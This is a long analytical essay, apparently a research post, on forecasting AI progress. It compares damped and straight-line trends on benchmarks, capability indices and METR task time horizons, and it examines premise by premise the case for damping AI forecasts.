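The score flattens after year 3, but ability grows at a constant rate throughout. A flattening score is therefore very weak evidence that AI progress is slowing.

Damping the raw score doesn't solve the problem. In year 2, a damped trend with φ = 0.8 has an impossible ceiling of 50 + 4 × 31.8 = 177 per cent. A better method is to forecast the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, because any forecast then converts back to a score below 100 per cent. In this example the log-odds equal the ability, so they form a straight line. On a real benchmark, lucky guesses raise the lowest possible score and faulty questions can lower the highest, so the forecaster has to rescale the scores first. If guessing gives 25 per cent and the best achievable score is 95 per cent, a raw score of 60 per cent is halfway between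 them and counts as 50 per cent.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that models reach the top of a new benchmark so quickly that researchers replace it with a harder one, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Each series is then too short to show a long-term trend, and nobody can forecast the scores of much later models on tests that don't exist yet.

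### Composite indices

An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) built a similar index for mathematics. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, then set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to make the index comparable with the ECI.

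The values 130 and 150 are arbitrary, like the zero point of the Celsius scale, so a rise from 130 to 150 doesn't mean a 15 per cent increase in capability. Percentage errors are equally meaningless. A forecast of 155 for an outcome of 150 is 3.3 per cent too high, but if the two reference models had been assigned 30 and 50 instead, the same miss would be 10 per cent. Taking logarithms of the index would be a mistake for the same reason. The ordinary damped trend doesn't have this problem, because shifting or rescaling the index shifts or rescales its forecasts in the same way.

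A forecaster can interpret a gain in the index by converting it to a change in time horizon, which has natural units. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. The 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would then correspond to four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. Linear growth in the ECI therefore means roughly exponential growth in the time horizon, and damping the trend in the index is roughly the same as damping the trend in the logarithm of the horizon. But the rule comes from models that METR has measured, so it may not hold for much stronger ones.

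The choice of models also affects the trend. METR found that Anthropic's version of the index has recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but this estimate includes unreleased models. An earlier estimate without the newest of them was 1.7, according to Infobae. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. A jump raises all later forecasts by the same number of points, while a steeper slope adds more each year. Naam attributes part of the acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which wouldn't speed up progress at the frontier.

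### METR's time horizons

The task time horizon has natural units and no fixed ceiling. METR has human professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI model then attempts every task six times. For each model, METR fits the curve

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

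where t is the task's length, h is the horizon at 50 per cent success and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of half-hour ones, so its 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model works, since models usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

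The frontier has risen quickly. The figures in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the last, which comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Date | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
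| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

The latest values are very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A statistician who works with METR noted in an online discussion that people had been timed completing only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. The other times were estimates. On tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, reportedly only about 60 per cent of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

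In November, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

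Changing the tasks can change the trend as well as the latest value. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models hadn't changed. Extrapolated over five years, this raises projected growth from about 2,100-fold to 15,700-fold.

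Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler did not test one possible bias. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

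Equal ratios of human time may not represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the recent growth more impressive, because the horizon in the table above doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, entirely above that range.

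### Eight curves tested on later data

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, or a straight line on the raw scale.

Epoch AI ran a more demanding test in April 2026 on four series: the ECI, its mathematics index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, compared the forecasts with the results of later models, then added one observation and repeated this. Their main measure was the forecast error over the next six months.

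Three of the four measures had accelerated. Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and to other models gave the most accurate forecasts overall. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their scores had jumped once and then risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the test doesn't establish a precise growth rate. A single straight line did best on the WeirdML index, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

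This is good evidence that a single long-run line was too low for three of the measures. It doesn't test damping, because none of the eight curves levels off. Two allow a slower slope after a break, but none shrinks the slope at every step. The researchers could also have fitted a damped version of the recent trend, which could have been more accurate than the long-run line. If the recent trend is 2.5 times as steep as the old one, damping it with φ = 0.8 still gives twice the old slope in the first year.

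Six months is also too short to test mild damping well, because a yearly φ of 0.95 removes only about 4 per cent of the growth over that period. The separate line for reasoning models couldn't be fitted until such models existed, so it wouldn't have helped someone forecasting in mid-2024, before the release of o1-preview that September.

### A sigmoid and its first outcomes

A sigmoid, or S-curve, is the usual alternative to endless exponential growth. METR rejected a logistic curve, which is one type of sigmoid, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

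Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the task time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that growth had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

Those errors aren't comparable, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the sigmoid to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. If a curve gives half the true value, the squared error in minutes is 4 for a 4-minute horizon and 6,400 for a 160-minute horizon. A few recent models therefore dominate the score, which METR's curve wasn't fitted to minimise. Ge and colleagues also measured the errors on the data they had used for fitting, so the result doesn't directly measure forecast accuracy.

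Later models provide a better test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after the estimated inflection with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes close to that point, its ceiling is at most about 4.5 hours. The preprint is dated 5 February 2026, and on 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours.

Part of the gap comes from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 7 hours, which is well below 12 but inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours and the continued growth in November make the simple sigmoid much harder to defend.

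Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that predicts a later slowdown. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, with estimated inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so results from the spring can't count against it. METR's November update is the first relevant evidence. The exponential trend continued, which counts against an early plateau, but the update came only a few months after the two forecasts diverged.

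Their mathematical argument doesn't depend on those dates. Multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points produces a long period of rapid growth, because new technologies take over as old ones level off. On a log scale, the growth rate then falls by roughly equal amounts as each technology matures, and growth stops once the last one has matured. Continued growth therefore depends on another advance as important as reasoning, and past horizons can't be used to determine whether one will arrive. Ge and colleagues make the same point and present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

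### Four curves with the same fit

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis, estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. It fits four possible paths for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

All four fitted almost equally well, including on a measure that leaves out one observation at a time and predicts it from the rest. Their forecasts were very different:

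| Path of ability | One-month horizon, average date | 125-year horizon, average date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

These dates are for 50 per cent success and seem to count a month as about 730 hours. On the straight-line path, which had a doubling time of 4.3 months, a working month of 167 hours would come about nine months earlier.

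The analysis gives damping only mixed support. The curve that levels off fitted as well as the others, so the data don't rule out a slowdown. But the power law could have represented slower-than-exponential growth, and the values that fitted best made growth faster than exponential. Leaving out single observations also tests how well a curve fills gaps in the record, not how well it forecasts beyond the end. The similar fit of the four curves is a reason for caution about long forecasts, but it doesn't show that all four outcomes are equally likely.

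The analysis also argued that METR's 80 per cent horizons were about ten times too long. The dispute is over how to treat tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI. A model might have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task of average difficulty, 95 per cent for an easier one and 46 per cent for one that is harder by the same amount in log-odds. Its average success rate on the easier and harder tasks would be about 70 per cent, so the 80 per cent horizon is shorter for a randomly chosen task than for one of average difficulty. METR staff replied that their simpler method already captures much of this variation. A statistician's separate model gave 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. An error by a constant factor would shift the dates of milestones without changing the growth rate.

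### Damping the time horizon

None of these comparisons tests a damped trend on later data, but figures from August 2025 allow a rough check. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, then put the year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. The table gives forecasts of the frontier time horizon six months later, starting from GPT-5's 3 hours.

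| Forecast for February 2026 | Hours |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.0 |
| Straight line on the log scale, doubling every 7 months | 5.4 |
| Damped on the log scale, φ = 0.8 a year, initially doubling every 135 days | 6.6 |
| Straight line on the log scale, doubling every 135 days | 7.7 |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (interval 5 to 66) |

Every forecast was below METR's estimate, and damping made the forecast slightly worse. But all three forecasts with a trend were inside the interval, and this is a single outcome after only six months. The check gives some reason to use the recent trend instead of the long-run one, but almost no evidence about φ.

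φ matters much more over longer periods. The following illustration, which is not a forecast, starts from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of four months, or three doublings a year. It does not start from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours because that value is at the limit of what METR could measure. METR's November figures, which are based on longer tasks, would be a better starting point for a current forecast, and the same method applies to them.

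With a yearly damping factor of φ, the number of doublings after h years is 3 × φ(1 − φʰ)/(1 − φ). The milestones are a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Yearly φ | Ceiling | Years to 167 hours | Years to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | none | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ hours | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | about 49,000 hours | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 272 hours | 3.6 | never |
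| 0.5 | 96 hours | never | never |

At φ = 0.8, damping delays the month-long milestone by only about five months, and the horizon levels off at about 25 working years. At φ = 0.5, the horizon can double only three more times, so it never reaches a month. It reaches a month only if φ is above about 0.56. Two people who both favour damping could therefore disagree about whether AI will ever complete month-long tasks.

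The starting value matters even more for the first milestone, 167 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The undamped trend reaches the milestone in 1.7 years from the low end and in less than half a year from the high end. Even with φ = 0.5, starting at 66 hours would raise the ceiling to 528 hours, and the trend would reach the milestone in under a year. Measuring the starting value more accurately would improve this forecast more than choosing carefully between φ = 0.8 and no damping.

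*METR Time Horizons*, another online analysis, estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because developers can't keep raising the share of their compute that they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That share can rise from 1 per cent to 10 and then to nearly 100, but no further.

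Like the dated slowdowns in compute growth, this argument supports a single drop in the slope. If growth in the illustration slowed to threefold per year after the first year, the horizon would reach 167 hours after 1.5 years and 2,000 hours after 3.8 years, and would keep growing without a ceiling. A damped trend with φ = 0.8 gives similar dates for both milestones, but the two forecasts diverge widely after that.

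### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In early 2025 Greenblatt thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have brought an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR used at the time, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Frontier models had passed 8 hours on METR's newer tasks by February 2026, about half a year later than the early expectation.

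The original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025 by researchers at the AI Futures Project, also overestimated progress on this measure. According to Naam, it had AI completing tasks that take people months by late 2026. An estimate based on Anthropic's capability index put the time horizon of the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Second Thoughts argued in May 2025 that METR's data were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, and that argument has held up well so far.

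The clearest miss in the other direction came from an extrapolated trend that was too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's time horizon on tasks it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had predicted horizons above 7 minutes by 2028 and of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they estimated that GPT-6 Astra had already reached about 15 to 40 minutes. They had few tasks hard enough to test the model, so they also gave a wider possible range of 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028. Damping the trend would have lowered the forecast and made the error larger.

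Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were too low as well. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Zvi considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, although that scenario overestimated how fast task length would grow.

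These cases are too few to rank forecasters or methods, and people are more likely to write about a striking miss than a roughly correct forecast. The errors seem to have different causes. The forecasts that were too high assumed a sharp acceleration, while the trend forecast for GPT-6 Astra was too low because growth sped up.

A forecast that is right about a benchmark can still be wrong about ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that, among tasks of a minute or longer, no model in METR's original results succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half, which more closely resembles real work. Naam compares the benchmark with tasks inside AI companies. Models there succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from capability indices were 33 and 41 times as long,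 respectively.

Much of that gap may come from how people measure a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert already familiar with the work might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten leaves a three- to fourfold gap, which is only seven or eight months of growth at a four-month doubling time.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon. If the slower growth continues, damping could be right for forecasts of real research work even if it is wrong for METR's tasks. But a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and researchers may give AI harder assignments as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

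## The argument from the competitions to AI forecasts, premise by premise

Damped trends did better than straight ones in the competitions, and forecasters usually extend AI trends without damping. It is tempting to conclude that AI forecasts are too high, but that conclusion needs several further steps. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, so the version here is a reconstruction in its strongest form:

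1. Across many series, damped trends are more accurate than straight extrapolation, and their advantage grows with the forecast horizon.
2. AI series resemble those series in the respects that made damping work.
3. The result still holds on a logarithmic scale and over longer horizons.
4. Nothing known about the drivers of AI progress gives better forecasts than the average rule.
5. Forecasters can choose a suitable φ.

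Therefore, forecasters should damp their central forecasts of AI progress.

The closest published advice is in Steven Schnaars's 1989 book *Megamistakes*, which reviewed thirty years of forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Gardner quotes his instruction to "cut or damp any trend estimates with which you are provided". Schnaars was most suspicious of accelerating trends, which had led to the largest errors. His advice covers technology, but it doesn't specify a value for φ or a scale.

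Writers on AI have made parts of the argument. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that AI trends have been remarkably consistent but can't continue indefinitely, which leaves open when the limits will matter. Ge and colleagues used fitted curves to argue that a plateau is plausible, without offering a firm forecast or appealing to the competitions. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) instead draws on quantitative finance to argue that forecasters who try many models and report one should widen their ranges, which is different from lowering the central forecast.

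### Premise 1: damping is more accurate on average

This premise has the best support. Gardner calls the damped trend the most accurate single extrapolation method on average, and *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a paper on retail forecasting, warns that constant trends make long-horizon forecasts too high. The average gain is modest, though. Armstrong's 2006 review of ten papers put it at about 4.6 per cent, and Armstrong and colleagues later recalculated it as 12 per cent using eight of those papers.

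The main objection is that strong yearly trends often persist. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives an example from demography, which the competitions covered. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but each time the decline continued at the old rate.

A defender can reply that the damped-trend method adapts to such series, because the fitted φ should be close to 1 when the trend is strong and steady. Fildes and Petropoulos provide some evidence for this. They tested several methods on 998 long monthly series from the third M-competition, moving the forecast date forward a month at a time. The damped trend was the most accurate method overall. Among series with a trend and a seasonal pattern, only the damped trend and ARIMA (the family of models behind Box-Jenkins forecasting) beat a seasonally adjusted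 naive forecast.

The reply makes the premise defensible but weakens the conclusion. If a forecaster fits a damped trend to a steady AI series and gets φ = 0.99, the competition evidence gives no reason to replace that estimate with 0.8. The evidence supports using a method that can damp the trend, which is a much weaker conclusion than that AI forecasts should generally be lowered.

### Premise 2: AI series are similar enough

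A forecaster who borrows an average from other series has to decide which series count as comparable. This is the reference-class problem, and the answer largely determines how much to damp:

| Reference class | Treatment of the trend that its history favours |
|---|---|
| Short, noisy economic series | Keep about half of the trend |
| Technologies with steadily falling costs | Little or no damping for about a decade |
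| Processor clock speed | A sudden stop |
| Speed of the leading supercomputer | A much lower slope after 2013 |
| Training compute from 1959 to 2012 | A steeper slope |

Averages over a mixed collection can hide large differences between its parts. For example, Fildes and Petropoulos found that ARIMA was about 35 per cent more accurate than simpler methods such as Holt's when the ranking of methods was stable over time.

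Some would object that AI is too unusual to have a reference class. Armstrong and colleagues recommend demanding evidence for any such claim, since investors in many speculative bubbles also believed that their situation was new. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives a more specific reason. It endorses simple extrapolation in many other domains, but predicts that extrapolation will dramatically underestimate AI because most of the future economic gains will come from tasks that AI can't do yet. A task on which every model scores zero has no trend to extend or damp. This objection is strong against forecasts of AI's economic effects but has less force against a forecast of the task time horizon, which already has a long record of growth.

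AI series also differ from competition series in that forecasters choose them partly because they have grown fast. Suppose ten measures of AI progress all truly grow by two doublings a year, and each estimated slope has a standard error of half a doubling. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 2.8 doublings a year. A forecaster who picked that measure for its speed should cut its estimated slope by more than a quarter, to the average of the ten. This selection effect gives no reason to cut the slope further every year, as a damped trend does.

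Epoch AI's results show some sign of this kind of selection. The organization found faster growth on three measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their efforts and a computer can check the answers. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a procedure that would make the choice of reference class less arbitrary. Five to twenty experts each list similar past situations, rate how similar they are and record how they turned out. The forecast is the most common outcome among the experts' closest matches. In a test on eight conflicts, including takeover battles and threats of war, the procedure reduced errors by 25 per cent compared with guessing. It hasn't been shown to work for growth trends, but a forecaster who used it would at least have to defend the comparison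 with monthly business data.

Even an estimate that ignores trends needs a reference class. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains how Tom Davidson estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence from the number of past "trials" that had failed to produce it. He used three definitions of a trial, each giving its own probability, and his central estimate was 8 per cent by 2036.

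### Premise 3: the result holds on a log scale

The main competition comparisons used trends on the raw scale, but the same series can lead to the opposite advice on a log scale. The next table gives forecasts made in June 2013 for the speed of the world's leading supercomputer ten years later. The raw-scale forecasts extend the latest jump in the record, about 16 petaflops in half a year, and the log-scale forecasts extend the average growth rate since 1993.

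| Forecast for June 2023, in petaflops | Raw scale | Log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 360 | 25,500 |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 a year | 150 | 360 |
| Outcome | 1,194 | 1,194 |

Whether damping improved the forecast depended on the scale. On the raw scale, the straight line was too low by a factor of three, and damping made the forecast worse. On the log scale, the straight line was too high by a factor of 21, and damping brought the forecast much closer.

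The choice of scale has mattered more than damping in forecasts of the task time horizon. The longest horizon rose from 40 minutes with o1 to 3 hours with GPT-5 in eight months. Damping that trend with a yearly φ of 0.8 gives a forecast for February 2026 of 4.5 hours on the raw scale and 7.8 hours on the log scale. METR's estimate for that month was 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5 hours. The raw-scale forecast would also have a ceiling of 17 hours, compared with about 25,000 hours on the log scale.

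A defender can adopt the log scale. Castle and colleagues did so for most of the yearly series in the fourth competition and still recommended damping growth rates. But those series mostly grew slowly. At 3 per cent a year, a series grows by 19 per cent over the six years of a yearly competition forecast, while a time horizon that doubles every four months grows by 19 per cent in a single month. The competitions tested forecasts six years ahead, but they did not test growth anywhere near several thousandfold.

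Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2, so a trend on the log scale that includes models from that range mixes easy doublings with hard ones. No value of φ corrects for this, because the distortion depends on task length, not on how far ahead the forecast extends. The premise remains untested for growth as fast as AI's.

### Premise 4: knowledge of the drivers adds nothing

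This is the weakest premise, because forecasters know a good deal about what drives AI progress. Some of what they know suggests slower growth, since training runs are approaching the length beyond which they stop being worthwhile, and no developer's share of the world's chips can keep doubling. AI-assisted research, however, could speed growth up. Astral Codex Ten uses the airspeed record as an example of a plateau that such knowledge could have helped predict. The record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop a successor.

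The best reply is that forecasts based on causes have often been poor. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. For her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power such a system would need by comparing it with the brain and other biological processes. Saks notes that her median date moved from about 2052 to about 2040 within two years. He also counts around seventy parameters in a later model by Davidson, enough to give a modeller many ways to reach a preferred answer.

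But a poor record for long forecasts of human-level AI doesn't show that causal knowledge is useless, which the premise requires. The original rule-based system used causal labels, and its forecasts six years ahead had an error about a fifth lower than the damped trend's. People who forecast AI benchmarks for 2025 also did reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 1.1 for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and an outcome of 1.13. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the median was 88 per cent and the outcome 80.9. Neither result includes a comparison with a damped trend, so they show only that informed forecasts can be useful a year ahead.

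The premise is more plausible if it is weakened to the claim that the known drivers push in both directions and nobody knows which will be stronger. That justifies a wider range of forecasts, but not a lower central forecast unless the forecaster has some reason to think the limits will matter more than the help from AI research.

### Premise 5: a suitable φ is available

AI series are short, and their latest values are imprecise. Suppose the true time horizon follows a straight line on the log scale from 12 hours, doubling every four months. After six months, a forecast with φ = 0.8 would be only 15 per cent below that line. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end. A measurement at six months that was equally imprecise and fell exactly on the line would favour φ = 1 over φ = 0.8 by odds of only about 1.03 to 1. A similar measurement after two years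 would favour φ = 1 by nearly 5 to 1, but by then the forecast would no longer be much use.

Without enough data to estimate φ, a forecaster could use the age of the trend. Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process about which we know nothing else will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it survives another h years is

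T / (T + h).

If the current era of AI is dated from 2019, T = 7, and Lindy's law gives the trend a 7/9 chance of surviving two more years and a 22 per cent chance of ending sooner. With φ = 0.8 a year, the chance of ending within two years would be 36 per cent. Under Lindy's law, the yearly risk also falls as the trend gets older, from 12.5 per cent in the first year to 11.1 per cent in the second, whereas with a constant φ it stays the same.

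The result depends on when the trend began. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. By February 2026 that faster trend was about a year and a half old, so its chance of ending within two years was 57 per cent. The forecast starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes three doublings a year until the trend ends, then no further growth. Averaging the possible paths on the log scale gives a two-year forecast of about 465 hours if the trend began in 2019 and about 169 if it began with reasoning models. Both exceed the 167 hours of a working month, though the second only just does.

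Astral Codex Ten, however, applies Lindy's law to the time until a trend changes shape, and growth could continue or even accelerate after that change. The law can therefore help a forecaster estimate how soon the current rate will become unreliable, but using that risk to justify a φ below 1 also requires assuming that growth usually slows afterwards.

### From a single forecast to a probability

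Even if all five premises were true, they would support only a better central forecast. The competition results that favour damping come from scoring single-number forecasts, and a method can score well on those without estimating the probability of any particular outcome. People asking about AI timelines usually want such a probability, for example the probability that AI can complete month-long tasks by a certain date.

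Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to φ = 1, 0.8 and 0.5 in the time-horizon illustration, which starts from 12 hours in February 2026 with an initial rate of three doublings a year:

| φ | After two years | Past 167 hours? | After three years | Past 2,000 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 hours | Yes | 6,144 hours | Yes |
| 0.8 | 240 hours | Yes | 695 hours | No |
| 0.5 | 57 hours | No | 74 hours | No |

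The probability that the horizon passes 167 hours within two years is two-thirds. A longer period doesn't raise it, because the remaining third is the case φ = 0.5, in which the horizon never passes 96 hours. For the same reason, the arrival time has no average, although its median is 1.7 years.

A single forecast can be badly misleading here. Averaging the three cases on the log scale gives 681 hours after three years, about a third of a 2,000-hour working year. Someone who saw only that number might ignore the possibility of year-long tasks, which has a probability of one-third. *The golden rule of forecasting* (2015), a commentary on the conservative rule, raised a related concern about the importance of highly improbable events, though a one-in-three chance isn't improbable.

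The starting value is uncertain too. If we treat METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours as a 95 per cent range, roughly normal on each side of 12 hours on the log scale, the chance of passing 167 hours within two years is almost 100 per cent with φ = 1, 79 per cent with φ = 0.8 and 11 per cent with φ = 0.5. These chances average 63 per cent, close to the original two-thirds. The φ = 0.5 case changes most, because it now has about a one-in-four chance of reaching 167 hours eventually.

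Even when every candidate value of φ gets equal weight, the choice of candidates determines much of the answer. Starting from exactly 12 hours, the horizon passes 167 hours within two years if φ is above about 0.73. The probability of this is 54 per cent if every value between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely, but 100 per cent if the forecaster considers only the usual software range of 0.8 to 0.98.

### Combining different kinds of growth

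All three cases assume that growth continues at its current rate or slows. A fuller set would also include an accelerating forecast and one based on the drivers of growth. In the next table, each doubling in the accelerating forecast takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The driver-based forecast assumes that, after the first year, growth falls to threefold a year.

| Forecast | Years to 167 hours | Years to 2,000 hours | Horizon after three years |
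|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1.1 | 1.8 | about 45 million hours |
| Straight line on the log scale | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6,144 hours |
| Driver-based slowdown | 1.5 | 3.8 | 864 hours |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 695 hours |

Armstrong and colleagues report that combining forecasts from different evidence-based methods reduced error by 15 per cent on average in the 14 papers that measured it. But averaging these four horizons gives about 11 million hours after three years, almost entirely because of the accelerating forecast. Four months later, that forecast becomes infinite, which makes the average infinite too.

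Averaging probabilities is better. Two of the four forecasts pass 2,000 hours within three years, so equal weights give a 50 per cent chance. A more careful version would give each forecast its own range of outcomes and average the four chances of passing 2,000 hours in that time. Even a carefully calculated range is not enough if it comes from only one growth curve. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives a 95 per cent range for reaching a 125-year horizon of June 2031 to October 2033 if ability grows in a straight line, and July 2028 to March 2032 if it follows a quadratic curve. The two ranges overlap by only nine months.

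### How to defend the weights

How much weight to give acceleration has been particularly controversial. The AI Futures Project's original forecast gave equal weight to exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton considered it unreasonable to give more than about 5 per cent weight to a faster-than-exponential curve fitted to METR's data. A member of the project largely agreed about what the data showed, but replied that the group had other reasons for expecting acceleration.

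If the forecaster gives acceleration a weight of 5 per cent and divides the rest equally among the other three forecasts, the chance of passing 2,000 hours within three years falls from 50 to 37 per cent. If acceleration and the straight line each get half the weight, the chance is 100 per cent. The dispute over weights therefore matters more than most disputes over φ.

One of the AI Futures Project's reasons is the conceptual argument that if an AI system will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite on a finite date. A reader who works in physics objected that such curves are "unphysical". Another difficulty is that METR measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than people do. A model could outperform everyone on very long tasks and still fail most of them, so its horizon would remain finite. The argument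 also doesn't establish the timing, so it doesn't justify forecasting faster growth next year, just as an eventual limit wouldn't justify forecasting slower growth next year.

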